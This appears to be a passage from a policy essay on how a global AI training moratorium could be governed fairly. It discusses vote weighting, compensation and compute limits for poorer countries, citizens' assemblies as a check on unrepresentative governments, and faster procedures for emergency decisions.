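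Goodin also argues that equal votes are harder to justify in a body that handles only one subject. In a national parliament, people with a lot at stake in one law have less at stake in another, so equal votes are roughly fair overall. Stakes don't balance out this way on a school board, and they wouldn't on a moratorium council. If extinction is the main concern, everyone has about the same stake, and votes should be proportional to population. If the main concern is lost income, countries with large AI industries have a better claim to extra weight. Asking governments how much they have at stake wouldn't help, because they would have an incentive to exaggerate.

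### Fairness to poorer countries

A ban could lock poorer countries into dependence on whoever has the best models when training stops. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divides its members into five recognised nuclear powers and the rest. Developing countries also have reasons to want better AI soon. For example, a model that could reliably diagnose illness would help most where doctors are scarce.

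A moratorium's effect on poorer countries depends heavily on where it sets the training limit. By MIRI's cost estimates, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, which a university or company in Brazil or Nigeria might be able to raise. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost around $100 million, so a ban above that level would hardly affect developers in most poorer countries. The higher limit would also let the leading companies keep improving their models for longer. A government that believes catastrophe is close would choose the lower limit anyway, but it should admit that this puts more of the burden on latecomers.

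Supporters of a moratorium answer that richer members can share the benefits. Scher and colleagues' draft offers members access to computing clusters for permitted uses. The UN High-level Advisory Body recommends a global fund for AI and a network to build expertise, though not as compensation for a ban. The Montreal Protocol's fund pays the extra costs developing countries face in giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, and those countries also got ten more years to comply. A training moratorium couldn't safely give them extra time, because a model trained in those years could be as dangerous as any other. It would have to compensate them with money and access to computing instead.

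Such promises have a mixed record. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half, partly because rich countries had bought up the supply. Access to AI is even easier to withdraw, as the United States showed in June 2026 when it halted foreign use of two Anthropic models. Poorer countries would be wise to ask for payment in advance, or for copies of approved models on computers they control. Having copies would give them more security but make the models easier to steal.

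Continuing the AI race doesn't guarantee poorer countries a share of the benefits. American and Chinese companies already decide which products to sell abroad and at what price, and most countries have no prospect of training a frontier model themselves. Under a moratorium, these countries would mainly lose the hope of better and cheaper models from others. If those models also carried a serious risk of catastrophe, a government in Accra or Dhaka might accept that loss if it were consulted.

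### Whether governments represent their people

Giving every government a seat would still leave many people unrepresented. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg estimated in 2025 that 72% of the world's people live in autocracies. China's government would speak in the council for 1.4 billion people who can't vote it out. Elected governments can also disagree with their voters on a particular issue. Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, but President Trump opposes global rules that might slow it.

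Citizens' assemblies could partly fill this gap. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, so that the group roughly matches the population, and give them time to question experts before they make recommendations. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. For the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, the organisers of the Global Assembly chose 100 people from around the world through a lottery weighted by where people live.

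A global assembly on AI could judge whether the public supports lifting a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute's statement would keep its ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in", and Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* repeats this condition. Neither explains how to measure it. Governments could agree not to lift a moratorium until an assembly had heard the evidence and approved, with surveys in many countries as a check. An assembly of a few hundred people would be small enough to brief properly, but its members would depend on the experts the organisers chose. An authoritarian government might also pressure its citizens who took part. Governments can also ignore an assembly's advice, as they mostly did in Glasgow.

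### The time it takes to consult everyone

Decisions take longer when many governments take part. The UN High-level Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, the General Assembly created it in August 2025, and its members took up their posts in February 2026. If a company were weeks away from finishing a dangerous model, 193 governments would not have time to debate whether to stop it.

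Governments could avoid this problem by separating urgent decisions from lasting ones. In Scher and colleagues' draft, emergency cuts to the training limits already lapse after thirty days unless the Council confirms them. A wider body could confirm them instead, perhaps with sixty or ninety days to decide. Officials could then act quickly, but no small group could keep an emergency measure in force indefinitely.

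A moratorium could also start with a few members and add many more later. Negotiations on the Montreal Protocol took about nine months, and only 24 countries and the European Community signed it on the first day. Three years later, the wider membership changed the voting rule and secured the fund. Early members of a moratorium could promise a similar review from the start. Poorer countries would need that promise written into the treaty, with a date, because the United States and China would have little reason to share control once the moratorium was working.
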